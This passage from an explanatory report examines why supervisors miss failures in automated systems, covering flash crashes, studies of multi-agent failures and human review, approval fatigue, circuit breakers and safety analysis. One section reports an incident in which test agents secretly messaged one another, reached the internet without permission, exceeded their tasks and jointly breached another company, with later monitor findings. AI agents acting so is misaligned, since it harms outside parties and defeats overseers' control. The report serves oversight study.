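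They also found that the sizes of these moves followed a different statistical pattern when the moves were shorter than about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes, which is close to the limits of human reaction. They concluded that below these times the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which programs alone set prices.

Their explanation is that fast programs crowd into the same few strategies. In their model, traders who look at the last *m* price movements have 2^(*m* + 1) strategies to choose from. A very fast program has to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 1,000 traders would average more than 60 per strategy. Price fluctuations grow in proportion to the number of traders when they crowd together, but only with the square root of that number when they act independently, because their trades mostly cancel out. With 100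 times as many traders, fluctuations would be 100 times as large under crowding, instead of 10 times.

Golub and colleagues disputed this with a study of 5,140 such events from four volatile months. They traced about 68% to intermarket sweep orders, which trade immediately at one exchange even if another has a better price. US rules require the trader to send orders to the other exchanges too, but only to fill the best quote at each. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $10. The next buyers at A offer $9.80 or less, while B has buyers for 1,000 more at $9.99. Someone selling 1,000 shares can send 100 to B and 900 to A. The price at A then falls by at least 2%, even though buyers at B would have paid $9.99 for those shares.

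A single order can therefore cause a crash without any other program reacting to it. Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty market rule was not the whole explanation, because upward spikes were as common as crashes. That pattern rules out a regulation that affects only falling prices, but it is consistent with sweep orders, which can push prices either way. However, Golub and colleagues chose the months with the most events, so the share caused by sweep orders may differ in calmer months. They also left more than a quarter of the events unclassified.

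Later data also favour a simpler explanation than crowding. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a slightly different set of 100 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on one day, 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares during a buying frenzy, so the increase may not be the result of more automation. Many events consisted largely of a single jump in the quoted price. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened beforehand, and larger jumps tended to follow smaller amounts of trading.

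Henrichs and colleagues think that traders briefly leave gaps when they cancel orders, and that an ordinary order then moves the price across a gap. People and programs can both do this. Henrichs and colleagues had no complete record of orders and do not rule out other causes. Johnson and colleagues likewise acknowledged that choosing between explanations might require data on who made each trade.

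Nobody in this dispute thinks a person could interrupt an event that lasts less than a second. The disagreement is about whether programs reacting to one another cause such events. An event's speed alone doesn't show that they did, because a single large order can also move a price faster than anyone can respond.

### Markets with AI traders

Researchers use simulated markets to test whether AI agents would make real ones more or less stable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models traded alongside a market maker and traders who bought and sold at random. Prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced the random traders. This happened with all three models tested, two from Anthropic and one from Google. The agents behaved alike, but they mostly recognised when the price was wrong and traded to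 correct it.

Similar behaviour is more dangerous when the agents share a mistake. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a simulation in which language models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced the asset together. It also cites a measurement in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market provided as much information as about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of *n* forecasters has the same correlation ρ, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which gives a correlation of about 0.68 here. The two simulations are compatible because agents that agree push the price towards the true value if they are right and away from it if they are wrong.

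*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also puts language models' measured decisions into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated decisions to cause a crash. None of the trading-agent designs it rated had the controls that market rules require. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, considers flash crashes caused by such agents "mechanistically plausible", for example if many of them sell at the same stop-loss level. It treats market simulations as a source of hypotheses, which is a fair description of the evidence so far because a simulated crash depends heavily on how researchers model the other traders.

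### Whether speed explains the missed failures

The table compares the time budget in each case described so far with the time people took to detect the failure. Some budgets are rough because hindsight makes early signs look clearer than they were.

| Case | Time budget | Time to detection | What went wrong first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, last drop before the pause | About 0.5 seconds | Too fast for a person; an automatic rule responded | No time for any step |
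| Very brief price moves | Under 1.5 seconds | Usually over before a person could act | No time for any step |
| Air France 447 | At most 4 minutes 23 seconds | The crew never recognised the stall | Understanding |
| Flash crash, from the start of the fund's sale | About 13 minutes | Falling prices were visible throughout | Understanding |
| 2003 blackout, from the first lost line | About 41 minutes | About 40 minutes | Noticing |
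| Knight Capital, from the first email | About 89 minutes | About 89 minutes | Noticing |
| Milford Haven refinery | About 5 hours | Alarms came early, but operators did not find the shut valve in time | Understanding |
| Knight Capital, the missed server | Up to 5 days | Nobody noticed before trading began | Noticing |
| The booksellers, from a price of $1,000 to the peak | About 6 weeks | About 6 weeks | Noticing |

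The AWS race condition is missing because AWS did not say how long its slow program had been delayed before the addresses disappeared. Axios reported that Waymo would not give a timeline of the San Francisco power cut, so that case is missing too.

Only the first two rows have time budgets close to or below the fastest human response time. Air France 447 is borderline because four minutes is enough time to lower an aircraft's nose but not much time to work out why the instruments seem to contradict one another. In the other six rows, people had between 13 minutes and six weeks. Speed is therefore a poor general explanation for why supervisors miss failures.

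These cases are well documented but are not a random sample, and counting individual events instead of cases gives a different answer. Johnson and colleagues found thousands of very brief price moves, so most of the events in the table were too fast for people to respond to, though most were also small. The booksellers' six weeks are weak evidence in the other direction, because an absurd price for one book did little harm and gave the sellers little reason to check.

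Several of the slow failures also ended quickly. The fund had been selling for 13 minutes before the E-mini's half-second drop. Knight's emails went unread for an hour and a half before the firm began losing about $10 million a minute. In Ohio, the first line failed an hour before the blackout began to spread. The early signs were easy to overlook or explain away, and little time was left once they became obvious.

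Slowing such a system down would give people more time to respond to obvious signs of failure, but it would not make them notice the early ones. Knight's staff could have prevented the whole loss before the market opened if someone had compared the code on eight servers or read one of the 97 emails.

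## Overseeing teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents keep written records of nearly everything they do, so their supervisors rarely lack information. But the records are usually too long to read while the agents are working, and an agent's mistake often looks like a sensible step. The main 2026 studies of people checking agents' work each used one agent at a time. The best evidence about large groups comes from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, weeks after staff had seen the first warning signs.

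### How agent teams fail

In a typical team, one agent plans the work, others carry out parts of it, and another checks the result. Such teams often do little better than a single agent on standard tests. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven popular software kits for building agent teams on more than 200 tasks and, with the help of six expert annotators, sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of failures from an early version of the study.

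| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 42% | An agent disregards its instructions, repeats steps or loses the earlier conversation |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent withholds information, ignores another agent's input or fails to ask about a missing detail |
| Checking the result | 21% | The team accepts an output without checking it properly |

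The peer-reviewed version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* explains that the researchers developed the 14 failure types from 150 traces, which are records of what agents did in each run, and then applied the types to a much larger set. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled the 1,642 traces in that set. The larger set is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests, because its labels depend on a model's judgement of why other models failed.

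The 37% does not measure the share of failures that came from interaction, because the middle group includes cases in which an agent acted against its own reasoning, which is a single agent's mistake. Conversely, some failures in the first group may have arisen between agents that each followed a poorly divided set of instructions.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government by the research organisation Gradient Institute, describes a hypothetical case that comes closer to a pure interaction failure. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes a summary to a booking agent. The summary does not mention a departure airport or a class of travel, so the booking agent assumes the usual ones for an executive leaving from head office. The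 contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city, even though the chatbot summarised the request accurately and the booking agent's assumptions are usually right.

Later studies describe similar problems but classify failures differently, so they do not show whether the share of each type has changed with newer models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined teams that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, but the second suggests that adding agents as a safeguard can make a team's forecast worse.

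An early mistake can also spread through a whole team. Reid and colleagues cite a study of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that about 75% of failures produced no error message. In these cases, the team finished normally and returned an answer that looked plausible but was unusable, and people discovered the problem only by inspecting the answer.

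Agents that belong to different organisations fail in further ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists types of failure that are missing from Cemri and colleagues' scheme because they occur only when agents have separate owners and private information. For example, one agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs. A supervisor in either organisation would see only their own side of such a failure.

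### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

After a failure, a supervisor usually wants to know which agent went wrong and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could work this out from the logs. Three experts labelled failures from 127 agent teams, naming for each failure the one agent mainly responsible and the step at which it made the mistake. They settled doubtful cases by discussion. The best automatic methods picked the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

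A supervisor who relied on such a method would look at the wrong agent almost half the time. Even after identifying the right agent, the supervisor would usually start from the wrong step and might correct a consequence of the mistake rather than the mistake.

People also find it difficult to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer collection of failures, three annotators who knew multi-agent systems well read complete traces. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This moderate agreement limits how precisely anyone can grade an automatic method, because the correct answers are partly a matter of judgement.

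Some failures may have no single agent at fault, but a method that must name one agent will name one anyway. The booking, for example, would have been right if the chatbot had asked the contractor about the departure airport, or if the booking agent had asked.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why tracing fails. The record may be incomplete, or complete but too complicated for anyone to find the decisive step. In the third case, which they call "diffuse causation", there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two, but with diffuse causation an investigator can attribute the failure only to the whole group.

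Tracing failures remained unreliable in 2026. When the MAESTRO researchers gave several language models the same final answers and definitions of failure, the models disagreed about what had gone wrong. In September, *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a new tracing method, still called the question of why agent teams depart from their intended course a "critical research gap".

### What people do when they check an agent's work

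The most detailed study of people overseeing an agent is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with one coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the rest it had a silent defect that those tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

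In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they checked the code in some way beyond the required tests. The table shows where their checking failed in the 43 tasks that still had a defect at the end.

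| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| The person made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| The person checked a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

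In the first three rows, which cover most of the misses, people never saw evidence that could have exposed the defect. But they had checked something, and their confidence reflected that. In 79% of the tasks where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they fixed the defect or missed it.

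After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, mainly because they targeted their checks and interpreted the output better. Their confidence hardly changed. An employer would have learned almost nothing about which code was safe to use by asking them how sure they were.

The time people spent on a task was a better guide to whether they fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, and self-described beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people do not seem to learn to check agents' work just by delegating to them often.

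An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at best.

The tasks were short and artificial, and one participant described them as too unimportant to deserve much effort. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. The finding about confidence should be more general, because it does not depend on how hard the defects were to find on average.

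Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether a better display helps people oversee an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies of 12 people each. In the first, people ran three unrelated tasks at once with the standard display, which lists each step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer, even though a person was there to correct the agent. In another task, the agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping basket. One participant believed the log, but the basket held only two.

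The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. People found the most errors with a summary that set out what the task required.

In the third study, a new display stated the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a warning, because a company that judged the display by speed and user satisfaction would have adopted it.

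### Correct answers from wrong methods

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answer, but people at work often use an agent because they do not know it, so they must judge the agent's method. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks acceptably.

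In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Anyone who had checked only the numbers would have approved the method for the next group of flies, where it might have given a badly wrong result.

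A second example from the laboratory resembles an interaction failure, although only one agent was involved. To label when a fly's leg was on the ground, the agent had to combine files from different programming environments. Python numbers list items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. Either convention works on its own, but if the agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one video frame and the code still runs without errors. The lead researcher's usual check was to plot the movements of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This check would miss the error because the legs would still alternate.

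A supervisor also has much more to read when there are several agents. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, was asked which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer it. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read the messages, which might be longer than it would take to look up the birthplaces.

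None of these studies tested people overseeing agents that affected one another's work. Even the three simultaneous tasks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study were independent. People would probably do worse with interacting agents, because finding a silent defect already depends on guessing what to test, and interactions add possibilities to consider. But that is an inference from studies of single agents.

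### Approval requests and oversight saturation

Developers commonly have agents ask for permission before taking risky actions. When OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before doing anything consequential. Passi and Singh object that a person can use such controls only if they can tell what the agent has done and when to stop it.

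In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, some users described approving commands without examining them. Some did this deliberately on unimportant work, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. If almost every request is harmless, approving almost everything is a reasonable habit. People searching for rare targets become reluctant to report one for the same reason. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex.

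The term "oversight saturation" describes a condition in which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their reviewers can properly examine. Suppose ten agents each ask for approval 12 times an hour, and a careful review takes two minutes. The reviewer receives 120 requests an hour and has time for 30. If a careful review catches 90% of harmful requests, and the reviewer picks 30 requests at random and approves the rest without review, the reviewer will catch only about 22% of the harmful ones.

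Overload is harder to see in a person overseeing AI agents than in one supervising robots or driverless cars. A car that needs help stops and waits, so a queue forms when its supervisor falls behind. But a reviewer can clear a queue of approval requests in seconds by clicking "yes", and the agents then work faster than they would under careful review. Reid and colleagues warn that a reviewer can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before a particular failure gets through as a result.

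One suggested remedy is to limit how many requests each reviewer has to handle. When requests exceed the limit, the system slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in more reviewers. To see whether the limit is right, an organisation can track how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they refuse one. A refusal rate close to zero could mean either that the agents are behaving well or that reviewers are approving requests without reading them.

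An organisation can test its reviewers by planting requests that it knows are bad and counting how many they catch. This takes a fair number of tests, because if a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to 81%. The results also cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

Reid and colleagues also recommend sorting requests by risk, so that an automatic rule approves minor, reversible actions and people review the rest. In the example above, suppose the rule approves 90 of the 120 requests, and those 90 include a tenth of the harmful ones. The reviewer then has time for all 30 remaining requests and catches 81% of all harmful requests instead of 22%.

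That is a large improvement for harm that a single request can cause, but it helps much less with interaction failures because the rule rates each request separately. A daily price change by one of the two booksellers' programs and the other program's response would each have looked minor and easy to reverse. Careful review has the same weakness if the reviewer sees one request at a time, since there may be no single request that they ought to refuse.

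Reid and colleagues treat "oversight illegibility" as a separate problem. The reasons for a decision may be spread over several agents, so that every log is readable but none is enough to explain the outcome. They suggest giving reviewers a diagram of how information moves between agents, and having them reconstruct finished jobs to measure how accurately and quickly they can do it. They also propose reserving some decisions for people, which is close to what Mitchell and colleagues recommend for maintaining supervisors' skills.

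### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The largest known failure to oversee a group of agents happened during a test at OpenAI. The test measured how well AI models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, so OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. It ran tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately, but some found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and hundreds of them later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

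The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own. | The report describes no response. |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. | An internal team saw this and saw an agent using the messages. |
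| 27 June | Agents in the security test used the messages and explored OpenAI's internal network. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents made the shared service unavailable. | Staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and blocked the routes they had found. |
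| 7–8 July | The tests resumed, and a day later agents set up a new way to exchange messages. | Leaders of the response did not know about the earlier messages or did not see their significance. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. | OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
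| 19 July | Agents gained wide access to OpenAI's own research systems. | A new alert arrived, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | | Staff connected the agents to the breach at Hugging Face and told the company. |

OpenAI had about 46 days between the first observation in May and the start of the breach. People noticed the activity at least twice in that time, whereas the staff in FirstEnergy's control room failed to notice their problem. On 27 June, the responders understood much of what was happening, since they had identified both the test and the messages, but they went wrong in deciding what to do.

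Their decision is easier to understand because the test was supposed to make agents attack software. Signs of an attack were therefore normal, and an alert that would have been alarming on an office network could look like evidence that the test was working.

In July, a service failed, and the staff found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the weaknesses involved, which was a fairly quick response to a security breach. But the agents still had the same impossible tasks and the same habit of looking for one another, and the new messages started about a day after the tests resumed. The people in charge in July apparently did not know what the June responders had learned about the messages.

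OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised the company's report for "a distinct lack of self-reflection" about its decisions and safety culture. The criticism is fair about 27 June, because the report mentions the advice not to stop the test in only one sentence and does not explain the reasons for it, although stopping it then was probably the best opportunity to prevent the breach.

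Outside investigators had trouble reading the evidence even after the attack. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Reading all the messages and files at one minute each would take one person almost 1,200 hours. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

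### How far the agents' interaction was to blame

The incident involved component failures as well as interaction failures. Many of the agents did not meet their own specifications, and the software that was supposed to contain them had flaws. Wijk and colleagues quote agents that acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. OpenAI found that while one of the models was still in training, agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. On 8 May, four days before the first message, one agent had tried to get around its restrictions.

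Wijk and colleagues found that the agents as a group reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The investigators examined 30 agents chosen at random and found that 9 had at some point received work from that agent, directly or through others.

The test helped bring the agents together. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time was likely to look for another way to succeed, and in doing so to find other agents with the same problem. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew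 other agents away from their goals.

The incident is therefore best described as many component failures made much worse by interaction. Without the messages, some agents would probably still have cheated or tried to reach the internet, as a few did in May, but a coordinated attack by 700 of them would have been very unlikely. If the agents had been better behaved, the messages might have done little harm.

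Many of the agents' actions looked dangerous on their own, so a reviewer who examined one agent at a time could have caught them. OpenAI's commercial coding product has a review system in which a second model examines risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI had not used this system in these tests, but later ran it on a selection of records from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

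This is good evidence that the misbehaviour could be seen by looking at each agent separately, but weaker evidence that the review system would have prevented the breach. OpenAI chose and ran the experiment itself, after it knew what had happened, and does not say how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged. That number could be high in a test where agents are supposed to attack software.

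OpenAI also says that a monitor it has since introduced, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and staff let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to pause the test, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

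## Safeguards that do not depend on a person noticing

OpenAI's new rule still relies on someone receiving an alert and judging it within 30 minutes. Other safeguards work even if nobody notices a problem. Designers can remove a dangerous interaction before the system runs, limit how far or how fast a failure can spread, or have a machine stop it. Every safeguard also adds a part to the system, and some have interacted badly with the other parts.

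### Looking for dangerous interactions in advance

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards one part at a time. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the parts, ask how each could fail and work out what would follow. FMEA can miss accidents in which no part fails, so Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars ride on ferries with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves and blocked the ferries until tow trucks could remove them. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the device would have covered faults such as a stuck motion sensor or a broken wire, but the sensor and wires were working properly.

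STPA has four steps, which the rental company could have applied like this:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. One loss is a stranded customer. A hazard is a state of the whole system, here a car that its rightful driver cannot start. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: the rightful driver must always be able to start the car.
2. Draw the control structure, a chart of what controls what and what information comes back. The device controls the ignition, and it receives signals about movement and the engine.
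3. Look for unsafe commands. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. Disabling the car is unsafe whenever someone other than a thief moves it with the engine off.
4. Explain how the unsafe command could come about. The device treats movement without the engine as theft, and its two signals are the same on a ferry as on a thief's tow truck. The company could then require, for example, that the driver's key cancels the lock.

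Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the Mars lander's crash in the same way, from the unsafe command back to the incorrect model of the lander's state and the misleading signal behind it.

People using the method still have to think of the ferry themselves, but it narrows the question. "When might someone lawfully move this car with its engine off?" is much easier to answer than "What could go wrong?"

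Deciding where the system ends is harder. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over, but the rental company did not control the ferries and the ferry operator did not control the cars. Likewise, neither bookseller controlled the other's prices. Even so, bordeebook could have asked when it would be unsafe to charge 27% more than profnath. One answer is "when profnath's price is already far too high", which is a reason to set a price limit even if nobody has foreseen the loop.

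Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. The extra causes often involved software or no failure. This is the developers' own account, and their main evidence is presentations at their workshops. Sulaman and colleagues got a less one-sided result in 2019 when they applied STPA and FMEA, a traditional method, to a car's collision-avoidance system. STPA found more software errors and slightly more interaction hazards, while FMEA found more component failures. An organisation that can afford both methods should probably use both.

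### Loosening the coupling

A price cap would have been a simple fix for the booksellers. Suppose profnath's program had a maximum price of $200, and bordeebook's price started at $100. On the fourth round, profnath's price reaches $200 and stops. Bordeebook's program sets its price at 1.270589 times that, or $254.12, and also stops. A cap on one program limits both prices, even if neither seller knows that the loop exists.

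The $200 cap would still have left the price at almost double the $106.23 that Profnath asked after someone intervened. A flat cap would also make a seller with thousands of listings sell a valuable first edition for $200. A better limit would depend on something outside the loop, such as five times the price of the cheapest used copy. The cheapest used copy was $35.54, so the cap would have been $177.70. This limit works only until sellers of used copies start basing their prices on those of new copies.

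A rate limit is weaker. If bordeebook's program could raise its price by at most 5% a day, the book would take 189 days to go from $100 to $1 million instead of 39, but someone would still have to notice and step in during those extra five months. Rate limits are much more useful when the original disturbance passes by itself, as in a retry storm, because slower retries let the server clear its backlog. Delays can also do harm if a part of the system acts on old information as a result, as the slow program did in the AWS outage.

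Isolation divides a system into groups that cannot affect one another. If a company splits its customers evenly among 20 separate groups of servers, a failure in one group affects 5% of customers. Isolation costs money because each group needs its own spare capacity. Groups that look separate also often share something. AWS ran its three Enactors independently in three zones, but all three wrote to the same address records.

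In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few machines or customers first. This tests components well but interactions poorly. Suppose a company plans to run 1,000 AI agents that can all affect one another, and starts with 10. It has tested 1% of the agents but only 45 of the 499,500 pairs, or about 0.009%. Doubling the number of agents at each stage is safer than jumping from 10 to 1,000, because each stage then has only about four times as many pairs as the one before. The company also needs a tested way to reverse the change. Knight Capital's attempt to undo its new code made its losses worse.

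### Market-wide circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that stops or slows activity when a measurement crosses a set limit. One paused futures trading for five seconds in May 2010. US stock exchanges adopted theirs after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, and they have had trouble choosing the limit since.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote for the SEC, describes the history of the triggers that halt trading across the market. The first triggers, in 1988, were equivalent to falls of 12% and 19%. The exchanges had fixed them in index points, so they represented smaller percentage falls as the market rose. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for 30 minutes after a fall of 4.54%. The Dow reached the second trigger 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the market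 closed for the day. The industry concluded that the triggers were too low, and that having them so close together may have added to the selling.

The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%. In the flash crash of May 2010 the Dow fell about 9%, so trading continued. A 10% fall would not have halted trading either, because that trigger did not apply after 2:30 PM and the crash began at 2:32.

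Since 2012 the triggers for the US market-wide circuit breakers have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. The first two stop all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless they come at or after 3:25 PM. The third stops trading for the rest of the day.

The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened. The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices also became less volatile afterwards.

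The Working Group concludes that the halts calmed the market "without causing harm". Its members run the exchanges or trade on them, and nobody can test how the market would have moved without the halts. A pause gives people time to think, but the index fell further after all four halts in March 2020, so some investors evidently still thought that shares were too expensive. On 18 March, the index later recovered to close 5.2% down.

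Part of this automatic safeguard depended on people listening to a telephone call. The futures exchange, CME, did not receive the automatic halt message. Instead, its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute after each trigger, by which time some 4,400 more contracts had been traded.

### Whether a halt attracts the fall it is meant to stop

Traders who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it starts and so cause it, which economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show with a mathematical model that prices become much more volatile as the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Their analysis of market data supports the model.

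Research by WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, suggests the opposite, finding that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group adds that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% trigger, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% trigger. This evidence covers only a few days, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when there was little time for a rush. The market drifted down to the trigger during normal trading only on 18 March.

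China had a much worse experience in January 2016 with a rule that halted trading at 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The rule closed the market on 4 and 7 January, and regulators then suspended it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to steady prices and delayed price discovery. The two triggers were only two percentage points apart, a narrower gap than the one that had caused trouble in New York in 1997. After the first halt, a trader can see that the market may soon close before they sell their shares. The wider gaps in the current US rule make that less pressing. I expect the magnet effect to depend quite heavily on the size of the gap, though neither study settles this.

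### 24 August 2015

The United States also has a circuit breaker for each security. In August 2015, a large company's shares could trade only within 5% of their average price over roughly the last five minutes, or within 10% early and late in the day (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). If quotes stayed at the edge of that band for more than 15 seconds, trading in the security stopped for at least five minutes.

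The rule treats each security separately, but some securities depend on others. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a collection of shares and itself trades like a share. Its price stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy the fund when it costs less than they do and sell it when it costs more. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said in a speech that traders need an orderly market in the holdings to value the fund reliably (Markets Media, *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks*, 2016).

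Prices plunged at the opening on Monday 24 August 2015, and many New York Stock Exchange shares opened late. Traders had trouble valuing exchange-traded funds (ETFs) while some of the funds' holdings were not trading, and many traders withdrew. The number of ETF shares on offer near the current price fell by more than 90% compared with a normal opening, according to a summary of an SEC staff study reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Ordinary sell orders then pushed the prices of some funds far below the value of their holdings.

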